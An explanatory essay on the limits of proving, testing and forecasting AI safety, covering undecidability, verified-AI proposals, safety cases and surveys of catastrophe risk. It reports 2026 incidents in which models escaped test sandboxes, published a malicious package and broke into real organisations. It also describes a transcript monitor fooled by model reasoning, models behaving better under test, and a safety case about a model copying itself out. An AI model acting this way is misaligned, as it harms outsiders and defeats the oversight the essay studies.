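The theorems do fit today's AI in one respect. Training produces a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody chose those numbers to make a proof possible. A developer who trains a model first and looks for a proof of safety afterwards is in much the same position as the checker that must handle any program it is given.

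### Finite machines, and machines that change

Turing's and Rice's theorems assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finite memory has finitely many possible states, so in principle someone could follow it until it stops or repeats itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a program can always decide whether one fixed finite system is safe. In the worst case, though, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. He compares it to chess, where a best move exists in each of about 10⁴⁴ positions, but no computer could work through them all. If the guarantee has to cover every possible finite system at once, the problem is undecidable again.

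Neural networks have similar worst cases. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the networks grow. He adds that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. They show that some systems are, and a designer can try to avoid those.

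Gumbau Mezquita's other main result is that no algorithm can determine, for every self-rewriting AI that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. The result again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the property of staying safe. He concludes that a lasting guarantee is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

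That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a thermostat rewrites its own program every midnight, so that it aims for 18 degrees one day and 21 the next. Its computation keeps changing, but a short proof shows that it will never aim above 21. Similarly, a self-improving AI might install only successors that come with a proof that they are safe and will follow the same rule. Gumbau Mezquita regards this method, known as proof-carrying code, as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. The sacrifice may be large, since nobody knows how far an AI could improve under such a rule.

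He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) had made a similar point about proofs. Someone has to verify the verifier, and the chain usually ends with a fallible human, so confidence in a proof can approach 100% but never reach it.

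However, a supervisor that only checks proofs can be far simpler than the system it supervises. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, and the checker is a small program that people have verified. Yampolskiy's remaining doubt is a problem for anyone who demands certainty, but it hardly matters if the goal is to keep the risk below a limit, because a mistake in a well-tested checker is much less likely than a mistake in what people ask it to check.

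### Building from proven parts

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts Rice's theorem and concludes that developers should design alignment into an AI from the start. Developers would start with a small set of components and operations already proved safe. If combining safe components in the permitted ways always produces a safe system, then every system built this way is safe, and developers could build an unlimited number of different systems.

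Melo and colleagues also require the system always to halt. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, because each layer performs a fixed number of calculations. One could then, in principle, test every input, but a network that reads just 125 characters (1,000 bits) has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. They therefore suggest adding a second program, the judge, which checks each output before anyone receives it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer.

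This assumes a judge that can recognise a harmful output, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty. The approach also makes the system less general. The stock answers reduce its accuracy, and a system that has to stop can't keep working for as long as a problem takes. Companies turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop that need not end. The judge approves outputs one at a time, which doesn't guarantee that their combined effect is harmless.

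A cap on the number of rounds restores the guarantee that the system will halt. Melo and colleagues would also like the system to have few enough final states, about 32, for human specialists to examine each one. The controller of a medical device might meet these conditions, but an AI that runs a company would not, because its work has no final state.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

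*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes guarantees that also cover what an AI does to the world outside the computer. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, assuming the world model is accurate, either that the AI meets the specification or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit. The AI can be as opaque as today's models.

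In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed starting with the hardware. Engineers would first build simple sensors, memory devices and processors with proofs, based on physics, that they work as specified and reveal any tampering. They would then assemble these into larger systems and verify each system from its parts. Some early products could be useful on their own, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips with a provable time limit or off switch.

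The scheme runs into trouble with a specification such as "no human dies as a result of anything the AI does," because "as a result" can cover too much. An AI that dispatches ambulances sends help to one patient before another, and some people will die who would have lived under a different choice. A strict reading of the specification would therefore forbid the AI to dispatch any ambulances.

A workable version would forbid the AI from raising the probability of a death by more than a stated amount, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Ammann's programme aims to be able to express specifications of this kind. The wording needs care, because a capable AI might satisfy it in a way the people who wrote it would hate, such as keeping everyone sedated in bed. But death is much easier to define than harm, and the death of everyone is easier to define than a single death.

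The world model is the first part to fail. Suppose the AI proposes to email some advice to a chemist. To prove that the email won't lead to a death, the verifier needs a model of what the chemist, and anyone the chemist passes the advice to, will do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would be a human-level AI.

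One way to allow for unpredictable people is to list the different things a person might do in the proof's model of the world. The verifier then has to show that the AI's action is safe whichever of them happens. But a malicious chemist could use a great deal of ordinary chemistry to kill. If the list includes that possibility, the verifier will reject almost every useful email the AI could send a chemist. If the list leaves it out, the proof holds only while people do nothing outside the list.

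Small errors in the model also add up. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. An AI that provably meets the specification in the model will then meet it in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million and one step per second, this guaranteed probability falls to 37% in under twelve days. Most errors wouldn't kill anyone, so the true probability could be much higher, but the proof guarantees only 37%.

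Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. The resulting guarantee may be too weak to be useful, like the one that falls to 37% in twelve days.

Another reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then challenge them. Anyone who makes this reply also accepts that the guarantee is only as good as those assumptions.

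They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. This argument seems weaker, because an AI trying to seize power needs to predict the consequences of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every way in which the AI's actions could kill. The verifier also needs a model that people can inspect, and the AI's own model may be encoded in its network in a form they can't read.

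### Cheaper proofs, narrower aims

Dalrymple became the first director of a programme based on this idea at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59m effort to develop safety standards for "transformational AI". The programme aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that such AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

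The programme's aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that a team training specialised ones had become much less valuable. The programme moved £18m from that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who has taken over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. That would protect people from attackers who use AI, a more modest aim than certifying the AI itself.

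AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude worked with the verification company Theorem to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

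Such testing can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes at 239 points where the tests enter the libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, a 13-million-line proof, in 11 days.

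So the verifier is no longer the weakest of the three parts, but a proof of memory safety is still far from a proof of survival. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whole numbers and requires no assumptions about the world. The proofs about the libraries hold only if the processor and operating system behave as modeled, and engineers know very well how those are supposed to behave. A proof that humanity will survive would need a model of every means by which an AI could kill people, including the actions of other people.

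Memory safety, which means that a program reads and writes only the memory it is supposed to, is also an unusually convenient property because much the same definition works for every program. Yet a memory-safe program can still do anything its author wants, including act as a computer virus. The software that runs a language model can be memory-safe too, but even a proof that it never crashes puts no limit on what the model writes, because that depends on the numbers the model learned in training.

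Even a proof about ordinary software covers only what someone modelled. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in the language Lean. The test exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the program needs in order to run but which the proof did not cover.

Proofs like these could still lower the risk of extinction. An AI trying to escape from a test environment can look for a bug in the software that confines it, and verifying that software would remove many of those bugs. The AI could still try to persuade someone to let it out.

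### A target that moves

Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks better proofs would not solve the underlying problem, because alignment has no fixed target to verify. People's values conflict and change over time, and behaviour is incomplete evidence of them. AI may also change those values. If years of using AI make people more willing to let it act for them, a system may meet a standard that it helped to lower.

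Even a clear intention can depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. He therefore objects to MIRI's demand that AI development stop until alignment is solved, because the demand assumes that alignment can be solved once and for all.

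Disagreement about values matters less for survival than for most other goals, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out and that is unlikely to change. Such disagreement matters more for existential catastrophe in the wider sense. People who would accept life in a refuge run by AI would write a different specification from people who would not, and an AI that gradually persuaded everyone to accept the refuge might satisfy the specification they wrote afterwards. The protein example is harder to answer because it depends on facts about the world, and a guarantee of survival would depend on the same kind of facts.

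Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and he includes restricting an agent to approved actions among the targets that people can state explicitly. But he argues that such guarantees don't combine. He cites an experiment with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Organisations made up of several of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less well. A developer who proved that each of a thousand agents takes only approved actions would therefore still need some other kind of evidence that those actions are safe in combination.

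## What testing and safety cases can show

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is safe usually test it. Although a single bad failure is enough to show that an AI system is dangerous, showing that it is safe takes many trials without a failure. The smaller the acceptable risk, the more trials are needed.

### How much testing a small risk needs

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^−*np* when *p* is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. Since e^−3 is about 5%, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A system that has passed 300 trials in a row might therefore still fail 1% of the time.

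The usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion flight hours. Testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets this limit. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years.

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates for critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli also asked whether debugging would help. They took a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% over six rounds of repairs, and assumed that it would keep falling at the same pace. The program would need 23 repairs to have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

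Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculate that if all you know about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, you should give it an even chance of failing within the next *t* hours. An engineer who needs a program to run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, has to be nearly convinced of its reliability before the test starts.

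Butler and Finelli reject the shortcut of running several separately written versions of a program and letting them vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

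### Why AI is harder to test

Accumulating enough hours of operation is less of an obstacle for AI. If 100 million people use a chatbot for an hour a day, that adds up to three billion hours in a month. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted a similar change in ordinary software after cheap computers made enormous simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the test set-up is realistic and whether it detects every failure.

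Heavy use also requires a stricter hourly limit. With 100 million hours of use a day, one disaster per billion hours would mean a disaster every ten days. For extinction, the number of users doesn't matter, because the relevant record is how long humanity has survived alongside the system. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years of survival since then rule out, with 95% confidence, only a constant yearly risk above 53%. (This figure uses the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because the approximation 3/*n* is inaccurate with so few trials.) Survival so far is therefore very weak evidence of safety, and people have to rely on what they know about the models' abilities and smaller failures.

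Safety tests are informative only if they resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a reliability figure from one environment to predict reliability in another. For advanced AI, the most important situation to test is one where the system has a real chance to seize power, but nobody can safely create that situation. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model will encounter after release, and that the most capable models keep showing new abilities for months afterwards. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, which is part of why Häggström calls the procedure circular.

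When the developer replaces the model, the record starts again. A long history of safe models gives some reassurance about the next one, but less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. Someone with no other information should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding next time. Ten safe models would therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh is unsafe. They think the formula is probably optimistic, since a new product may differ from the old ones in important ways. People with independent reasons to expect safety can reasonably estimate a lower risk, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than the record.

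Finally, debugging requires someone to survive the failure and repair the fault. For extinction, the first failure would be the last.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lets a developer combine tests with proofs, audits and facts about the system's design. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says the claim must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

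Imagine a company that wants to use a powerful model for programming on its own network. Its top claim might be that if the model tries to copy itself out of the network, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. The case could rest on four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Every route out of the network passes through a monitored gateway. | An audit of the network, and proofs about the gateway's software |
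| The monitor stops at least 99% of staged escape attempts. | 300 staged attempts, all of which it stopped |
| The model's own attempts would be no harder to stop than the staged ones. | Skilled testers designed the attempts with the model's help |
| The system in use is the one that the testers examined. | An automatic check that blocks any change until the testers have repeated their work |

The second sub-claim applies the rule of three. The third is the weakest, because the testers may not have thought of what the model would do. The case also does not cover how often the model may try to escape. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the model would more likely than not have escaped by its 69th attempt, so the company would also need a rule to shut the model down after catching an attempt.

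Doubts about the assumptions limit what any safety case can show. Littlewood and Strigini suggest allowing for these doubts cautiously, by supposing that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. If the case shows a risk *r* when its assumptions hold, and there is a probability *q* that one of them is false, the total risk is at most *q* + *r*. If a case shows a one-in-a-million risk but has a 1% chance of a false assumption, it supports an upper limit on the total risk of only about 1%. This is often too pessimistic, since many false assumptions do no harm. But getting the limit down to one in a million requires being nearly certain of the assumptions or showing that the system would stay safe without them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that more evidence can increase confidence in a claim about reliability but can rarely remove all doubt.

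### Unable, contained or trustworthy

A developer can argue that a frontier model cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would contain the model, or that people can trust it not to try.

Inability is the easiest of these to test, because testers can watch the model fail at the necessary tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating on its own and gathering resources. Häggström points out that OpenAI called for further research on those risks but released the model anyway, much as the Manhattan Project physicists had called for further work before the first nuclear test. Arguments from inability stop holding as models improve, and ability is also getting harder to measure. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily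 on how METR chose to handle the data.

Containment can work even if the model has dangerous goals, as in the example of the company network. It gets harder as models become better at finding gaps that people have missed. Human testers still find gaps too, as when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Containment also makes a model less useful, because it can't run a business from inside a sealed network.

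For a superintelligence, the only argument left may be that it is trustworthy. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it contains no faults at all. An AI with no goal that could lead it to harm humanity would be like the fault-free program, in that its risk would not add up over time. But tests of a model's behaviour are weak evidence about its goals in untested situations, and those goals would also have to stay the same as the model learned or rewrote itself.

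Anthropic's risk reports come closest to published safety cases for frontier models. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argues that there is a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, then published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. The outside review is a strength, but "very low" is not a number, so nobody can compare it with a numerical limit. The public also can't check all the evidence. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

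Neither organisation knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' computer systems during a test in January. Anthropic did not discover this until August. The break-in doesn't refute the report's conclusion, which concerns a much larger disaster, but it was evidence about the same model.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own past test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into real organisations. Each model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a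 configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the exercise included it. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

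At first Anthropic considered these closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on the models' own accounts of what they believed. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing their task, and that they were reckless. Its pre-release tests had given no warning, and it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

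The investigation found problems in other evidence too:

- **Counting failures:** Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases as serious as the first four.
- **Monitoring:** One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.
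- **Choosing between models:** Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The second had less training in respecting boundaries and did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation and employees found it more useful. Anthropic released the second version and now considers leaving out that training a mistake.

Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done, so the incidents are not evidence that the models wanted power. The models were also running without the safeguards that the public versions have, which would probably have stopped them.

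Newer models seem to behave better. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. It is hard to know what these figures imply for real use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models took harmful actions only when they had written that some or all of the situation was fake, as it was in this case.

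Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but not every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

### Outside assessors and staged release

Outsiders now have a better chance of finding such problems. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate them and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

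That agreement initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. An assessor with good access may still not be free to publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it see the model's raw reasoning and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire from the pilot study. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

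OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessment helps validate safety claims and protects against blind spots. Outside assessment can do both when a company has overlooked or misread its own evidence, but it can do little when the evidence does not exist.

Häggström thinks this is the situation with catastrophic risk. He accepts that testing has seemed to work so far, since no released model has caused a society-wide disaster, but he attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities. Nobody will know in advance which model is the first truly dangerous one, so he would treat the next one as if it were. He also objects that testers have to run a model before it is released, and he worried that it might manipulate them. In 2026 the people harmed during tests were mostly outsiders who did not know a test was taking place.

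Developers can reply that they learn the most from real use, and that releasing models in stages lets them learn while the stakes are still low. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests, which it might never have known to write if it had waited for tests that could catch everything before giving anyone access.

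This is a good reply for ordinary failures. Littlewood and Strigini also allow that society might set looser requirements for a system early in its life, but they want people to treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk and not stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

Staged release may also build confidence that an AI won't cause a catastrophe, depending on how large the stages are. Littlewood and Strigini explain that gradual improvement can, in principle, make a conventional product extremely reliable. Each new version must change only a little, in ways that engineers understand, and must stay in use long enough to build up a convincing record. AI companies replace their models every few months and often discover only later how the new ones differ. Smaller and slower steps would make the record more informative. Even then, an AI that wanted power and could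 plan ahead would have a reason to behave well as long as people could still stop it.

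## Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

When a system can't be proved or tested to be safe, experts can still estimate how likely a disaster is. Thousands of AI researchers and forecasters have done this for AI, and their estimates range from far below 1% to 90%. They differ partly because people disagree and partly because the estimates are for different events.

### The newest forecasts

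The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the most recent large set. The institute regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert, whose answer falls in the middle of the group, gave these probabilities:

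| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it counts as advanced AI because it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The second row is therefore the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to build advanced AI in the next few years.

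These estimates are not forecasts of extinction, because a catastrophe that kills ten per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, could leave more than seven billion alive. The same experts' estimates for sudden extinction should therefore be lower, though nobody can tell from these answers how much lower. The question also leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and societies get less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting in time to prevent one that killed 10% of humanity. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI.

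Estimates are much higher for less severe events. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%.

A different panel's estimates sound even more pessimistic, but they cover very different events. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nobody acts to reduce them, and five more than 10% likely to do so even if people take pragmatic precautions. "Catastrophic" here could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the same study,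 lists fraud among the risks, and fraud might pass $100 billion through millions of small thefts. A headline about a 10% chance of AI catastrophe could describe either panel's estimates.

### Researchers and famous names

The best-known survey, now mostly of historical interest, dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by its lead researcher Katja Grace, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. The first was about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example. The second was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and had three versions, one of which added a limit of 100 years. Across the first question and the three versions of the second, three of the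 median answers were 5% and the other was 10%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but was still preparing the results in October 2025.

Grace says it is unclear how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Figures from individuals are at least as hard to compare. These come from Axios and from If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI:

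| Person | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | AI kills all humans within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% |
| Hinton, speaking of his personal estimate (2024) | "The existential threat" | Over 50% |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
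| Christiano (2023) | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of such AI | 46% |

Either of Christiano's figures could be called his p(doom), but one is more than twice the other. His ten-year period also begins when someone builds the AI, while Hubinger's began in September 2026.

On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares give another objection to p(doom). One person may give a high figure because they think humanity cannot prevent disaster, and another because they think humanity could prevent it but won't. Conversely, someone who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but also sure that governments will ban it, should have a p(doom) near zero. The argument against building advanced AI depends on the probability of extinction if somebody builds it, and hardly any of the famous figures state that condition.

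### Beliefs without a record

An insurer can base a driver's 5% chance of an accident next year on records of thousands of similar drivers, but nobody has records of other civilisations that built advanced AI. Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly he expects the event. Roughly speaking, he would consider nine-to-one odds fair for a bet on it, assuming the winnings could be collected.

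Degrees of belief can still be better or worse. A weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days to which she gave a 10% chance. Someone forecasting human extinction gets no such feedback, because it has never happened and nobody would survive to check the forecast. Answers to the institute's question about 50 deaths can eventually be checked, but people who are good at predicting small AI disasters may be bad at predicting large ones.

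*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this is a difference of degree. The engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to work with contested, imprecise judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. That's fair, although the *Challenger* engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights. The nearest equivalents for AI are incidents like the break-ins of 2026, which were far less severe than extinction.

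Another way to constrain the guesses is to find events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and count how often they ended badly. Freitas-Groff made several such comparisons in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and estimated the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six. Estimates are higher when they rely more on what happened to other species after humans arrived, and much lower when they rely on comparisons with asteroids and other known threats to humanity.

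Past inventions seem the most natural comparison, but the estimate depends on how many of them one counts as threatening. If *n* earlier inventions looked as if they might kill everyone and none did, then under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption the next such invention has a 0.5/(*n* + 1) probability of killing everyone. Counting seven threatening inventions gives about 6%, and counting eighty gives about 0.6%.

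Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

### Objections to the surveys

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several AI researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

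The wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. Grace cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which one group gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower when shown examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". She doubts that this explains her result. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, but felt obliged to enter a whole percentage, would presumably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they had meant a minuscule number.

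Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that existential risk was generally not their main worry. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

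The respondents may also be unrepresentative, since only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email, and she points out that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences. Others distrust the group's funding from the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of money into AI safety.

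Grace has a good reply to the charge that worried people skewed the result. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole group. But that last finding also means the estimate may not owe much to careful analysis, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any.

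Grace says the figures refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, though she does not present them as reliable forecasts. She also says that governments are betting on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. The survey supports her first claim, but it can't show that 5% is closer to the truth than 0.5%.

A more substantive objection is that killing everyone is physically hard. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, asked whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could do it. They concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and spread out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999%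 would leave about 8,000. A few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

But they did not find extinction impossible. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help deploy it. Vermeer's argument is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than the catastrophes in the institute's survey. It is weaker against a scenario in which AI has already taken control, since the AI could then kill the survivors gradually. It does not apply to a loss of control that leaves everyone alive.

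### One expert says 1%, another says 50%

Experts who have read the same arguments and watched the same models put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. At least some of them must be badly wrong, and nobody has a track record that would identify which. Modest disagreements about separate steps can compound into a range this wide, as they did when Cappelen and colleagues multiplied the chances that each of their survival stories would fail.

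Suppose you trust two experts equally, and one puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 50%. The simple average is 25.5%. You could instead take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the square root of their product is about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%. If the first expert says one in a million instead of 1%, the simple average falls only to 25%, but the odds method gives 0.1%.

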